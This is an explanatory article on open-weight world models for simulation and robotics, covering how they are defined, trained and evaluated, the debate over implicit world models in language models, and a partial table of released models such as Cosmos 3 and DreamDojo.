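# Open-weight world models for simulation and robotics: what they are and how their quality is evaluated

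## What is a world model, and how does it differ from a language model?

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Robot developers use these models to see the likely result of a movement before a robot makes it. Since 2025, companies and laboratories have released many world models, including NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, for anyone to download.

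Suppose a robot arm is about to push a cup across a table with its gripper. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including where the cup and gripper are, how fast they are moving, how heavy the cup is, and how much friction there is with the table. The robot never has the full state. It has an *observation*, such as a camera image and joint sensor readings, and the image may not show whether the cup is full. An *action* is a command to the arm. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives a typical format of seven numbers: six for the position and orientation of the end effector (the working end of the arm, here the gripper) and one for opening or closing it. A *policy* is the program that chooses the next action based on what the robot has observed and what someone has asked it to do.

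Unlike the policy, the world model predicts the next observation from the observations so far and a proposed action. The prediction might be an image with the cup four centimetres further left or lying on its side. If the developer feeds each predicted image back in with another action, the resulting sequence is called a *rollout*. A model is *open-weight* if others can download its trained parameters and run them, whether or not its code and training data are public. A *checkpoint* is one saved set of those parameters.

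### The definition, symbol by symbol

In Zhu's notation, a world model of this kind is a learned probability distribution:

pθ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, aₜ is the action at time t, and the history hₜ is the sequence o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ. The vertical bar means "given". The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts and that people download in an open-weight release.

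The model outputs a distribution because one image and one command seldom determine the outcome. A push near the rim may slide the cup or tip it, depending on its weight, which the image doesn't show. Zhu breaks the true distribution into three parts: how probable each hidden state is given the history, how that state changes under the action, and what the sensors would then register. A learned model need not compute these parts separately, as long as its final prediction is right. The decomposition explains why the history matters. The model can estimate speed from two frames but not from one, and an earlier push that barely moved the cup suggests that the cup is heavy.

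To train the model, the developer collects many recorded triples of history, action and next observation, and adjusts θ to make the recorded next observations more probable.

Some models predict a state instead of an image. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, lists several forms this state can take: object positions and velocities, tracked points, logical facts such as "the cup is on the table", and latents, which are compressed numerical representations inside the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent as a learned summary of the history, not the physical state itself, and says that whether the summary is adequate depends on the question it is used to answer. Two histories can lead to the same prediction about whether the robot will finish its task but differ in a fact that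 determines whether an action is safe. For example, a latent might preserve a cup's position but drop the steam above it, which is a sign that the contents are hot.

Not everyone uses the term this way. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works, that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher judges it by whether it improves performance on a task. Two papers can therefore both report strong progress without having comparable results. The survey proposes three conditions that separate a usable simulator from a one-step predictor. The simulator's rollouts must stay coherent over many steps, a change of action must change the predicted future in a stable and sensible direction, and the predicted futures must obey the laws of the domain. A model can meet one condition and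 fail another, for instance by producing smooth, coherent video that hardly responds to the action.

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term "world model" in machine learning in 1990, when he proposed recurrent neural networks (networks with a running memory) that predict future observations and are used to train an agent. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with agents that learned to drive a virtual car and play a video game inside simulations that their own networks generated.

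### Four points of comparison

A language model also predicts what comes next, and it is trained on nearly the same principle, but it predicts a token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. A world model that predicts images must predict hundreds of thousands or millions of pixel values for each frame, and most of them, such as those showing the grain of the table or the light on the wall, are irrelevant to the task.

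The two also differ in what they condition on. A language model conditions on the preceding text. That text may describe an action, but the training objective doesn't mark it as an action or separate it from its result. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which learn from pairs of action and outcome, from language models, whose training objective has no explicit notion of action.

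The two kinds of model therefore learn from different data. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text. For world models, Zhu distinguishes passive video, which is abundant but doesn't record commands, from robot recordings that pair each observation with the command the robot was following at that moment. Recordings with commands are expensive because someone has to run a robot to make them, and much of the engineering in the field is aimed at needing fewer of them.

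Language models and world models also differ in how their errors are detected. During training, a language model's prediction counts as wrong when it differs from the actual text, so a false statement about cups counts as correct if it matches the text. Researchers can test a world model's prediction directly by pushing the cup, photographing the table, and comparing the photograph with the predicted image. They can test a language model's verbal forecast the same way, but "the cup will slide" is compatible with almost any distance, while a predicted image shows where the cup will end up. Testing a predicted distribution is harder because it takes many pushes to distinguish a 70% chance of tipping from a 90% chance, and some of those pushes will break the cup.

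### Why a text-to-video generator is not enough

A system that turns a written prompt into video also predicts frames, but it has no input for the robot's command. Zhu points out that a predictor with no action input implicitly averages over the actions in its training data. In symbols, it learns the sum, over all actions a, of p(a | hₜ) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, a), where the first factor describes what the people or robots in the videos tended to do.

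Suppose that in 95 of 100 training clips the gripper pushes low and the cup slides, and in the other five it pushes the rim and the cup falls over. Given a new image of a gripper near a cup, before it is clear where the gripper will push, the passive predictor will assign a probability of about 95% to sliding. That forecast is correct for clips like these but useless to a robot considering a push at the rim, because the model has no input specifying where the gripper will push.

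A text prompt narrows the average but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues order the possible action inputs from concrete to abstract: motor commands, interface actions such as moving a camera, latent actions inferred from unlabelled video, and language. Models at the language end can sketch how a task might unfold, but they offer little low-level control. Prompts also often specify the outcome that a world model is supposed to predict from the command, as in "A gripper slides a cup to the left."

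Passive video is still worth learning from. Zhu expects that knowledge from it can carry over to an action-conditioned model, which takes a specified action as input, and may reduce the amount of labelled robot data that the model needs. Another approach leaves the video model unchanged and adds an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one frame to the next. But the predicted video may show something that no command can produce.

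### Do language models contain world models anyway?

Text often describes actions and their consequences, so a system that predicts text well might need an internal representation of the world the text describes, which researchers call an implicit world model. It is hard to test for one using prose, because nobody can write down the complete true state of the world in a novel. Most experiments therefore use board games and street maps, where the true state is known.

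In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's discs. The training data contained only lists of moves, with one token per square, and did not include the rules or a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal play, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization does not explain this accuracy, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the team removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree.

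The team then used probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from the network's internal activations. A nonlinear probe recovered the contents of each square with an error as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. When the team changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as flipped, the network's predicted moves shifted to those legal on the altered board, so its predictions depend partly on its internal representation of the board.

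*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the nonlinear probe in the original study is itself a small network, so it might be computing the board rather than reading it from the model. Linear probes are too simple to compute a board, but Li and colleagues had found that their error never fell below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered the objection by showing that linear probes work when each square is labelled "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". They also showed that vector arithmetic on this representation steers the model's moves.

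The main challenge to this evidence came from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal next moves is a weak test. For example, if Connect-4 is played on a board 1,000 rows high until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random without seeing the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Their stricter test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, as it must if it tracks the state. They trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi directions through Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. Almost every predicted turn was legal, but a network trained on shortest routes passed the same-state test only 10% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the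 share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The street map they reconstructed from even the best network's output contained impossible streets and flyovers.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of that best network, which was trained on random walks through the city. They found a faithful map despite the network's errors, so bad behaviour does not prove that a map is missing. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the encoded position, the network's next turn fit the new place in 93% of 200 test scenes, against 8% for edits with a random intersection. The errors arose because the network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes, and on long, unfamiliar routes the signal for the true position weakens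 until a wrong one interferes. When the team artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes completed despite forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The other taxi networks did much worse in the same study. The last column of the table comes from Beckmann and colleagues, and the rest comes from Vafa and colleagues.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-state test passed | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy |
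|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 10% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest paths with noise | about 100% | 5% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99.6% |

All three networks perform similarly on the easy test, but only the one trained on random walks learned a good map. In Othello, too, the network trained on random games passed the stricter tests, while the one trained on championship games failed them. This pattern is a concern for robotics because a collection of successful demonstrations resembles the shortest routes far more than the random walks.

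A sequence model can also predict accurately without relying on the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it forecast them accurately, then gave it a little more training to output the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should do this easily, but this one produced a nonsensical force law that differed between slices of the data.

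The Othello and taxi experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem, both for and against world models in chatbots. The tokens in those experiments are actions in a small world with fixed rules, so the networks had a form of action data that ordinary prose does not supply. The evidence for language models proper is thinner. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who recovered the coordinates of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2. Those activations represent how things are, whereas a world model in the sense of the formula needs to represent how things change under an action.

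### LeCun's objection and a theorem

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, has made the most prominent case against language models. His 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* argues that intelligence requires predictive models of the world, and he holds that systems trained only on text cannot predict anything beyond text. The premise that language models are trained only on text is less accurate now, since developers also train them on images and through reinforcement learning in interactive settings. A weaker version of his objection still holds. Zhu, who is sympathetic to implicit world models, grants that standard language pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons.

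By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment in its policy, whatever its architecture or training. The proof gives a method for extracting that model from the agent's behaviour alone.

The cup makes the recipe concrete. Let P be the probability that a certain push tips it. Offer the agent two alternative goals for n pushes, with the cup set upright in between: tip it at most k times, or tip it more than k times. Its opening move signals which goal it has chosen, and a competent agent chooses the likelier one. Now raise k step by step. The agent switches near the point where the two goals are equally likely, which is close to n × P, and so the switching point gives an estimate of P. The error of the estimate is at most

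√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P at one half and δ at 10%, the bound is about 0.11 for n = 51 and about 0.03 for n = 501. Longer competence forces a better model.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes needs no world model. Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, that the number of states is finite, and that every state can be reached from every other, which is not true if something can break irreversibly, such as a cup. They stress that finding a world model in an agent's policy does not show that the agent uses it to plan. In a test world with 20 states and 5 actions, they could extract the model even though the agents failed some goals completely, which suggests that the theorem's strict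 competence condition is stronger than necessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state.

LeCun's position and the theorem are compatible. His position concerns what text can teach, while the theorem concerns what a competent agent must have learned, by whatever route. They would conflict if a system trained only on text succeeded at long physical tasks, but none of the experiments above involves such a system. The theorem would apply to language models working in kitchens only if they were competent agents, which nobody in this debate has established.

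### Where the border blurs

The distinction is also weakening in engineering. Zhu shows that the two kinds of model differ little formally. A robot's experience can be encoded as one long sequence of tokens (task, observation, action, observation, action) and used to train an ordinary next-token predictor. The network learns a policy when the next item is an action and the world-model distribution given above when it is an observation. Researchers have also trained language models to predict how a web page will respond to a click, which makes them action-conditioned world models of a digital environment.

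Robot systems combine these parts in several ways. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a model of images and text, and it outputs only actions. A world-action model (WAM) predicts both the future and the robot's own actions, so it can also serve as a policy. Cosmos 3 joins a next-token transformer for reasoning to a second network that generates video and actions. The name on a download page is therefore little help in deciding whether a checkpoint is a world model. A checkpoint that accepts a motor command and returns the frames that should follow is a world model in the sense of the formula, even if part of it is a language model.

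## How does a world model learn to predict the next moment?

Most current world models convert images into latents and predict those instead of raw pixels. The designs differ in what the latents must preserve. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes latent-dynamics models, which predict how a compact state changes over time; video generators, which produce future frames; and joint-embedding models, which predict abstract features without generating images. Of the 163 surveyed papers that built a system, 100 use diffusion or autoregressive generation, 29 use latent dynamics or latent actions, and five use joint-embedding prediction. The survey concentrated on generative models, so it probably undercounts joint-embedding models.

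### Latent dynamics: practising in a compressed world

Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agents had three parts. An encoder compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, a recurrent network predicted the next list from the current one and the action, and a small controller chose the actions. The PlaNet and Dreamer systems that followed kept this arrangement but split the state in two. The network computes one part deterministically from the previous state and action, so it works as a memory. It samples the other part from a predicted distribution, which allows for more than one possible outcome.

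During training, the model predicts the next state from the previous state and the action, and the encoder computes the same state from the real next image. Training reduces the difference between the two. Once they are close enough, the model can produce rollouts without any images, and a policy can practise on these rollouts without damaging real objects. The method also works outside games, and a variant called DayDreamer learned on a physical robot.

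In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) scaled the recipe to two billion parameters and tested the resulting model, Dreamer 4, in Minecraft. They first trained a tokenizer, a network that compresses frames, by making it reconstruct images with up to 90% of the patches hidden. They trained a second network, the dynamics model, to predict the compressed frames from earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. They then added outputs for the next action (the policy) and the reward, and trained both on recorded play. Finally, they froze the world model and trained the policy inside it with reinforcement learning. The model generated what followed each action, the reward output scored it, and training made higher-scoring actions more probable. A penalty kept the policy close to the recorded players' behaviour.

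Hafner and colleagues gave the dynamics part of the network no access to the task, so that only actions can directly influence the predicted future. With that access, it could learn that a request for a diamond tends to precede a diamond, regardless of what the agent does in between.

The policy learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and did not interact with the game until the final test. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long episodes. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to do this. The policy made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings. Practice inside the world model explains part of this performance, because the same network did worse when it only imitated the recorded players.

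### Video generation: removing noise step by step

Video generators also begin with a tokenizer, but their latents must hold enough detail to redraw the frames. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang et al., 2026), a robot world model built at NVIDIA with several universities, uses a tokenizer that turns every four frames into one latent frame. A second network then learns to recover clean latents from noisy ones.

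To make a training example, the developer takes the latents x of a recorded clip, draws random noise ε of the same shape, and mixes them:

y = (1 − τ) · x + τ · ε

The network's task is to work out from y which way the noise lies. The *flow-matching loss* measures how badly it does:

L(θ) = E ‖ u(y, τ, c; θ) − (ε − x) ‖²

- τ is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise).
- c stands for the conditions, such as the starting image and the robot's action.
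- u is the network's output, and θ is its parameters.
- ε − x is the correct answer, called the velocity because it is the rate at which y changes as τ rises.
- The double bars with the square add up the squared differences between output and answer, and E averages over clips, noise draws and noise levels.

Take a single latent number with a clean value of 2, a noise value of −1 and τ = 0.25. The mixture y is 1.25 and the correct velocity is −3. A network that outputs −3 has in effect found the clean value, since 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2. (Some papers reverse the convention. In Dreamer 4, which also uses a form of flow matching, 1 means clean and the velocity is x − ε.)

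When the model makes a prediction, it has no clean clip, so it starts from pure noise. It computes a velocity, moves a small step against it, and repeats. DreamDojo's full model takes 35 such steps. A single jump would produce a blur of a standing cup and a fallen one, because pure noise is compatible with every possible future and the squared loss is lowest when the network outputs their average. After a few small steps, the noisy clip y is already closer to one outcome, so the network averages over a narrower range of futures.

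Different starting noise leads to different futures, which is how this design represents the probability distribution in the previous section's formula. If a push tips the cup 70% of the time, about 70 of 100 generated videos should show it tipping.

The action enters the model through c. DreamDojo expresses each action as a change from the robot's recent pose and groups four consecutive actions with the latent frame they affect. A small network converts the four actions into a vector and adds it to the vector that encodes the noise level. The sum sets how strongly each block of the main network scales and shifts its internal values, so the action influences every block at every denoising step. Whether the finished video follows the action still depends heavily on the training data.

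### Joint-embedding prediction: features instead of pixels

LeCun's 2022 position paper also proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which leaves out the irrelevant pixels. At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than a million hours of internet video in *V-JEPA 2*.

They hide patches of a clip and train two networks together. An encoder E turns the visible part x into features, and a predictor P uses them to predict the features of the whole clip y at the hidden places:

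minimise ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y) ‖₁

Here Δ marks which patches are missing, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. E′ is a copy of the encoder whose parameters are a slow-moving average of E's. E′ computes the targets, and the training signal does not adjust them directly. This guards against collapse, in which the encoder gives every video the same features because those are the easiest to predict.

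This model has no action input. To add one, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, including failed attempts. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the features of the next frame from the features of the current frame, the position of the end effector and a seven-number action.

The developer gives the robot a goal as a photograph, and the model plans by search:

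1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw 800 candidate actions at random.
3. Predict the features that would follow each one, and measure their distance from the goal's features.
4. Keep the closest candidates, centre the next random draw on them, and repeat, ten rounds in all.
5. Execute the action, take a new photograph, and start again.

V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds per action on one consumer graphics card. An early Cosmos video generator, adapted to the same robot data for comparison, needed four minutes with a tenth as many candidates. That works out to about 2 milliseconds per prediction for V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 for Cosmos. V-JEPA 2-AC is faster mainly because it is a small network that needs one pass per prediction, with no denoising. Smaller latents are not the reason, since it describes each frame with 360,448 feature values, more than the 196,608 colour values in the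 image itself.

In one laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 50%, while the Cosmos version never succeeded at either task. Both grasped the box in 20% of trials. Each task had only ten trials, and the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with a Cosmos model, so the comparison is better evidence of how much computation planning with video takes than of how well the best video generators could plan.

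The model also had two practical weaknesses. First, it had to infer from the image which direction "left" was for the robot, often without the robot's base in view, so the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout. Second, when the team plotted the distance to the goal against the action in one test, the lowest point was in the right direction but at only half the correct length. Replanning after every move hides this kind of error because the robot can make up the remaining distance with its next moves.

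Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues published the successor, *RoboJEPA*, in October 2026. They trained predictors of up to eight billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions, and released all the checkpoints. They switched to the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder because larger predictors did not reliably perform better with the old one. *JEPA-WAM* (2026), which uses the new encoder in a robot policy, describes the encoder's features as having explicit spatial structure, which may explain the difference.

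RoboJEPA's largest model grasped an object in 67% of real trials, lifted one in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The older V-JEPA 2-AC scored higher on pick-and-place, but it received three goal photographs for that task, including one of the object already in the gripper, while RoboJEPA received only the final scene. Zholus and colleagues also found that prediction error fell smoothly as training compute grew. They fitted a curve to models of up to two billion parameters, and it closely matched the errors of the four- and eight-billion-parameter models. By the same curve, the largest models are near the lowest error attainable with the current data and method, so increasing size alone may not help much further.

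### Learning from video without action labels

V-JEPA 2 learns first from unlabelled video and then from a small set of robot recordings. Dreamer 4 learns from video with and without recorded actions together, using a placeholder where the action is missing. To test how many action labels this requires, Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all 2,541 hours of their Minecraft video but included the actions for only 100 of them. On one measure of image similarity, its action-conditioned predictions matched those of a model trained with every action. On another, they recovered 85% of the benefit of training with every action. With ten hours of actions, the figures were 75% and 53% respectively. In a second test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, and the model still recovered about three quarters or more of the benefit in two dimensions of the game that look quite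 different.

Minecraft has one set of controls, but a person's hand and a robot's gripper have no controls in common, and Gao and colleagues wanted to train on video of people. Their dataset contains 44,711 hours of first-person video, which they describe as the largest dataset so far for training a world model. Of these, 43,827 hours come from a crowdsourced set showing people at home and at work. Almost none of the video has labels that describe the hand movements in a form a robot could use.

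Their solution is the *latent action*, a label that a separate network infers from the video itself. An encoder takes two consecutive frames and compresses whatever distinguishes them into 32 numbers. A decoder receives those numbers and the first frame, and must reconstruct the second. The training objective, which the network maximises, is

log p(fₜ₊₁ | â, fₜ) − β · KL( q(â | fₜ, fₜ₊₁) ‖ p(â) )

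where f is a frame and â is the latent action. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q for the latent action strays from a simple default p, and β (one millionth here) sets the weight of that penalty. Thirty-two numbers cannot hold a picture of a kitchen. The decoder already has the kitchen from the first frame, so the best use of the numbers is to encode what moved.

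Gao and colleagues grouped frame pairs by their latent actions and found that people and robots making the same movement fell into the same groups. The training objective doesn't guarantee this, because it would also reward the encoder for recording other changes between the frames, such as a door swinging in a draught.

Training then runs in three stages:

- **Pretraining.** The team started from NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 video generator and trained it on the human video with latent actions as the condition. They made versions with two and 14 billion parameters, using 256 H100 processors.
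- **Post-training on one robot.** A latent action comes from a frame that has already happened, so nobody can use it to command a robot. The team replaced the first layer of the action network with a fresh one that accepts a particular robot's commands, and trained the whole model on that robot's recordings. This set can be small and come from a few locations, because the model has already learned about objects from the human video.
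- **Distillation.** A faster student model learned to reproduce the output of the finished one. It takes four denoising steps where its teacher takes 35, and it generates frames in order, so it can respond to commands as they arrive. Speed rose from 2.72 to 10.81 frames per second on one H100, at 640 × 480 pixels.

Gao and colleagues tested whether latent actions help by comparing four ways of pretraining, each followed by the same robot training. The test videos showed a humanoid robot handling objects that did not appear in the robot's own training data. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, and a higher score means the prediction is closer to the real video.

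| Pretraining | Objects from the laboratory set | Objects from a household set |
|---|---|---|
| No human video | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Human video, no actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Human video, latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Human video, hand motion from tracking devices | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Latent actions gave most of the improvement that tracking gloves and headsets gave, without the equipment. Plain video without actions did not help on the household objects. All the differences are small, though. The gain of 0.39 decibels in the last column corresponds to roughly 9% less squared pixel error. The score averages over the entire image, most of which is background, so it could hide either a larger improvement around the hand or no improvement there.

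### Why long rollouts drift

In a rollout, an error in the first prediction becomes part of the input for the second, whichever of the three designs produced it.

Let sₜ be the true position of the cup at step t, ŝₜ the predicted position, and g the model, with the same actions in both cases. Suppose that the model's prediction from a true position is off by at most e. Suppose also that when two inputs differ by some distance, the model's outputs differ by at most L times that distance. The gap after the next step then has two sources:

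|g(ŝₜ) − sₜ₊₁| ≤ |g(ŝₜ) − g(sₜ)| + |g(sₜ) − sₜ₊₁| ≤ L · |ŝₜ − sₜ| + e

The old gap grows by a factor of up to L, and a new error of up to e joins it. The rollout starts from a real observation with no gap, so the limit is e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After H steps it is

S = e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

Multiplying by L and subtracting the original cancels everything except the ends: LS − S = e(L^H − 1). Hence, for any L other than 1,

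S = e (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

If each step adds an error of 1 mm and L = 1.05, the accumulated error after 50 steps is at most (1.05⁵⁰ − 1) / 0.05 mm, or about 21 cm. A model that seems almost perfect on single steps may therefore predict, 50 steps ahead, that the cup is on the wrong side of the table.

Most of the 21 cm error comes from amplification. If L were 1, the errors would only add up, to 5 cm. If L were 0.95, old errors would shrink and the total would never exceed 2 cm, however long the rollout. Halving the error per step reduces the total from 21 cm to 10.5 cm, while lowering L from 1.05 to 1.02 reduces it to 8.5 cm. Reducing how much a model amplifies its earlier errors can therefore improve a rollout more than making each prediction more accurate.

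The formula gives an upper bound, and the real error is often smaller because errors partly cancel. But the formula can also underestimate the error, because it assumes that L is the same everywhere. When a gripper closes near the rim of a cup, a difference of one millimetre can determine whether it grasps the cup or misses, so L is briefly very large. Once a rollout has drifted far enough, the model also receives images unlike any in its training data, and the values of e and L may no longer hold.

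### Training on the model's own output

Ordinary training always uses real past frames as input, so the model never has to continue from a flawed one. The usual remedy is to have the model predict several steps ahead during training, with each prediction fed back in as input, and to penalise errors in the later steps too. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained this way with two steps.

RoboJEPA compares training with two-step and ten-step rollouts. After two-step training, its models did poorly at planning a path around a kitchen appliance in simulation, and larger models did not reliably do better. The model with 300 million parameters beat the one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues then repeated only the last phase of training, using ten-step rollouts and higher-resolution images. Prediction error fell and planning improved steadily with model size, although models with fewer than 300 million parameters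 still could not get around the appliance. Because the team changed rollout length and resolution together, we can't tell how much each contributed, but the shorter rollouts had not trained the models for the kind of prediction that planning needs.

Dreamer 4 addresses the same problem in two other ways. Its network outputs the clean latents instead of the velocity, because the velocity contains fine-grained noise, and small mistakes in reproducing it build up from frame to frame. Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to past frames when the model is running, so that imperfections in its own output matter less.

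DreamDojo's student model also trains on its own frames, in sequences of 13 to 49, although its teacher handles only 13 at a time. Over a one-minute rollout, the student still scores lower than the teacher, at 13.1 decibels against 14.1. Both scores are far below the roughly 20 decibels in the table above, which comes from clips of about five seconds.

### Memory, and a minute of LingBot-World

A model can lose a scene by forgetting it as well as by drifting. If the camera turns away from the cup and back, the model can redraw the cup correctly only if its inputs still include some record of it. A transformer keeps that record in a key-value cache, a buffer that stores intermediate results for recent frames so that the network need not recompute them. The buffer has a fixed length, so older frames drop out. It covers 9.6 seconds in Dreamer 4 and 12 frames, or little more than a second, in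 DreamDojo's student model. Even that short buffer lets the student restore an object that an arm has briefly covered, which the teacher model cannot do because it works from a single frame.

To build LingBot-World, which is designed to generate minutes of video, the Robbyant Team (2026), in *Advancing Open-source World Models*, trained a public video generator, Wan2.2, on five-second clips and then on progressively longer ones, up to 60 seconds. As the clips got longer, the team did a larger share of the training at high noise levels, where a model determines the overall layout of a scene. The training data included game recordings and rendered scenes with paths that leave a place and return to it, so the model could reduce its loss by remembering the place.

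The team then taught the model to accept camera rotations and keyboard commands. They froze the video network and trained only small added layers, so that the scarce action data would not degrade the picture quality. The model still processed a whole clip at once, including later frames. To make it interactive, they restricted each chunk of frames to using only itself and earlier chunks. They then trained a few-step student model on its own rollouts with a rolling cache. Storing everything needed to correct a minute-long rollout would exhaust the processors' memory, so they applied corrections only through the most recent steps. They also trained another network to distinguish real video from generated video, which gave the student a training signal that did not depend on its teacher.

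The fast version produces 16 frames per second. In the team's examples, Stonehenge keeps its shape after 60 seconds out of view, and a car that leaves the picture reappears further down the road. Some videos run for ten minutes.

The team selected these examples. Their one numerical comparison covers 100 videos of more than 30 seconds, and its "overall consistency" score measures how well a video matches its text prompt, not whether a landmark comes back unchanged. The team reports that the memory is unstable because it depends on the context window and has no separate store, and that long scenes gradually lose their structure. The actions are those of someone walking through a scene. Picking up a particular cup from a cluttered table remains difficult for the model, so its minute of consistency does not yet carry over to a robot arm.

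### What each design gives up

A video generator is relatively slow, but anyone can watch its prediction and notice errors, such as a cup passing through the gripper. The video does not show quantities such as weight or grip force. A user can query a physics simulator for these, but *From Generation to Simulation* found that only six of the 163 papers it examined had models that let a user query the state of objects or their physical parameters while running.

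In latent-dynamics models, a smaller state lets the policy practise faster but makes the encoder discard more detail. Even Dreamer 4, whose state is large for a Dreamer model, sometimes blurs the items in a player's inventory or changes them over time. A policy that practises in such a model cannot learn to depend on anything the state leaves out.

Joint-embedding models are quick to plan with, but they predict lists of features that people can't read. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn RoboJEPA's features into video. For each frame that has features, the decoder generates three more to fill the gaps. It is also a generative model with its own tendencies, so a grasp that looks convincing in the video may come partly from the decoder.

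RoboJEPA also returns a single prediction, whereas a video generator can return many. When the outcome of a push is uncertain, the prediction that minimizes RoboJEPA's expected loss is the median of each feature, which follows the more common outcome. Its prediction for a push that tips the cup three times in ten would therefore look much like its prediction for a push that never tips it.

Features can leave out motion as well. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, so the features of a single frame cannot show which way a cup is rolling. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) identifies a "velocity blind spot" of this kind in JEPA world models and confirms it on official checkpoints. Representing pose and motion separately corrected the problem and improved planning.

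## Which open-weight world models exist, and what is released with them?

Most open-weight world models now available to robot developers are video generators with some way of handling actions. NVIDIA's Cosmos family began as separate models. According to NVIDIA's product summary *LLM Info* (2026), Predict generates future video, Transfer generates video that follows a depth map or outline, and Reason answers questions about video. Cosmos 3, released on 31 May 2026, does all three.

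Other developers have more specific aims. Robbyant's LingBot-World generates scenes that a user can walk through. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for testing robot policies without a robot. Dexmal's *DW05* (2026) predicts video, actions and a value, which is an estimate of how promising the current state is.

Two separate projects are named OpenWAM. *OPENWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, introduces a world-action model that can generate video and actions together, independently, or one after the other in either order. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies which pretraining choices matter, and appears below as OpenWAM-Study, the name on its checkpoints. The newest model in the table is Praxis-1, a world-action model whose weights became public on 11 November with Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026).

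In the table, "in" means the model accepts actions and predicts their result, and "out" means it generates actions. The last column lists only what the developers confirm. A dash marks an unconfirmed size or licence.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Actions | Licence | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Meta | 2025 | 0.3 billion, plus encoder | In: seven numbers for the end effector | – | Weights |
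| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | NVIDIA | 2025 | 2 and 14 billion | In: robot actions, after further training | NVIDIA Open Model License | Weights, code, benchmarks |
| LingBot-World | Robbyant | 2026 | 28 billion | In: camera rotation and keyboard | – | Weights, inference code |
| DreamDojo | NVIDIA and universities | 2026 | 2 and 14 billion | In: changes in robot pose | – | Weights |
| Cosmos 3 | NVIDIA | May 2026 | 4, 16 and 64 billion | In and out: changes in pose, gripper opening | OpenMDW-1.1 | Weights, training code, synthetic data, benchmark |
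| OpenWAM | Stanford | June 2026 | 5 billion (video part) | In and out: robot actions | – | Weights, code |
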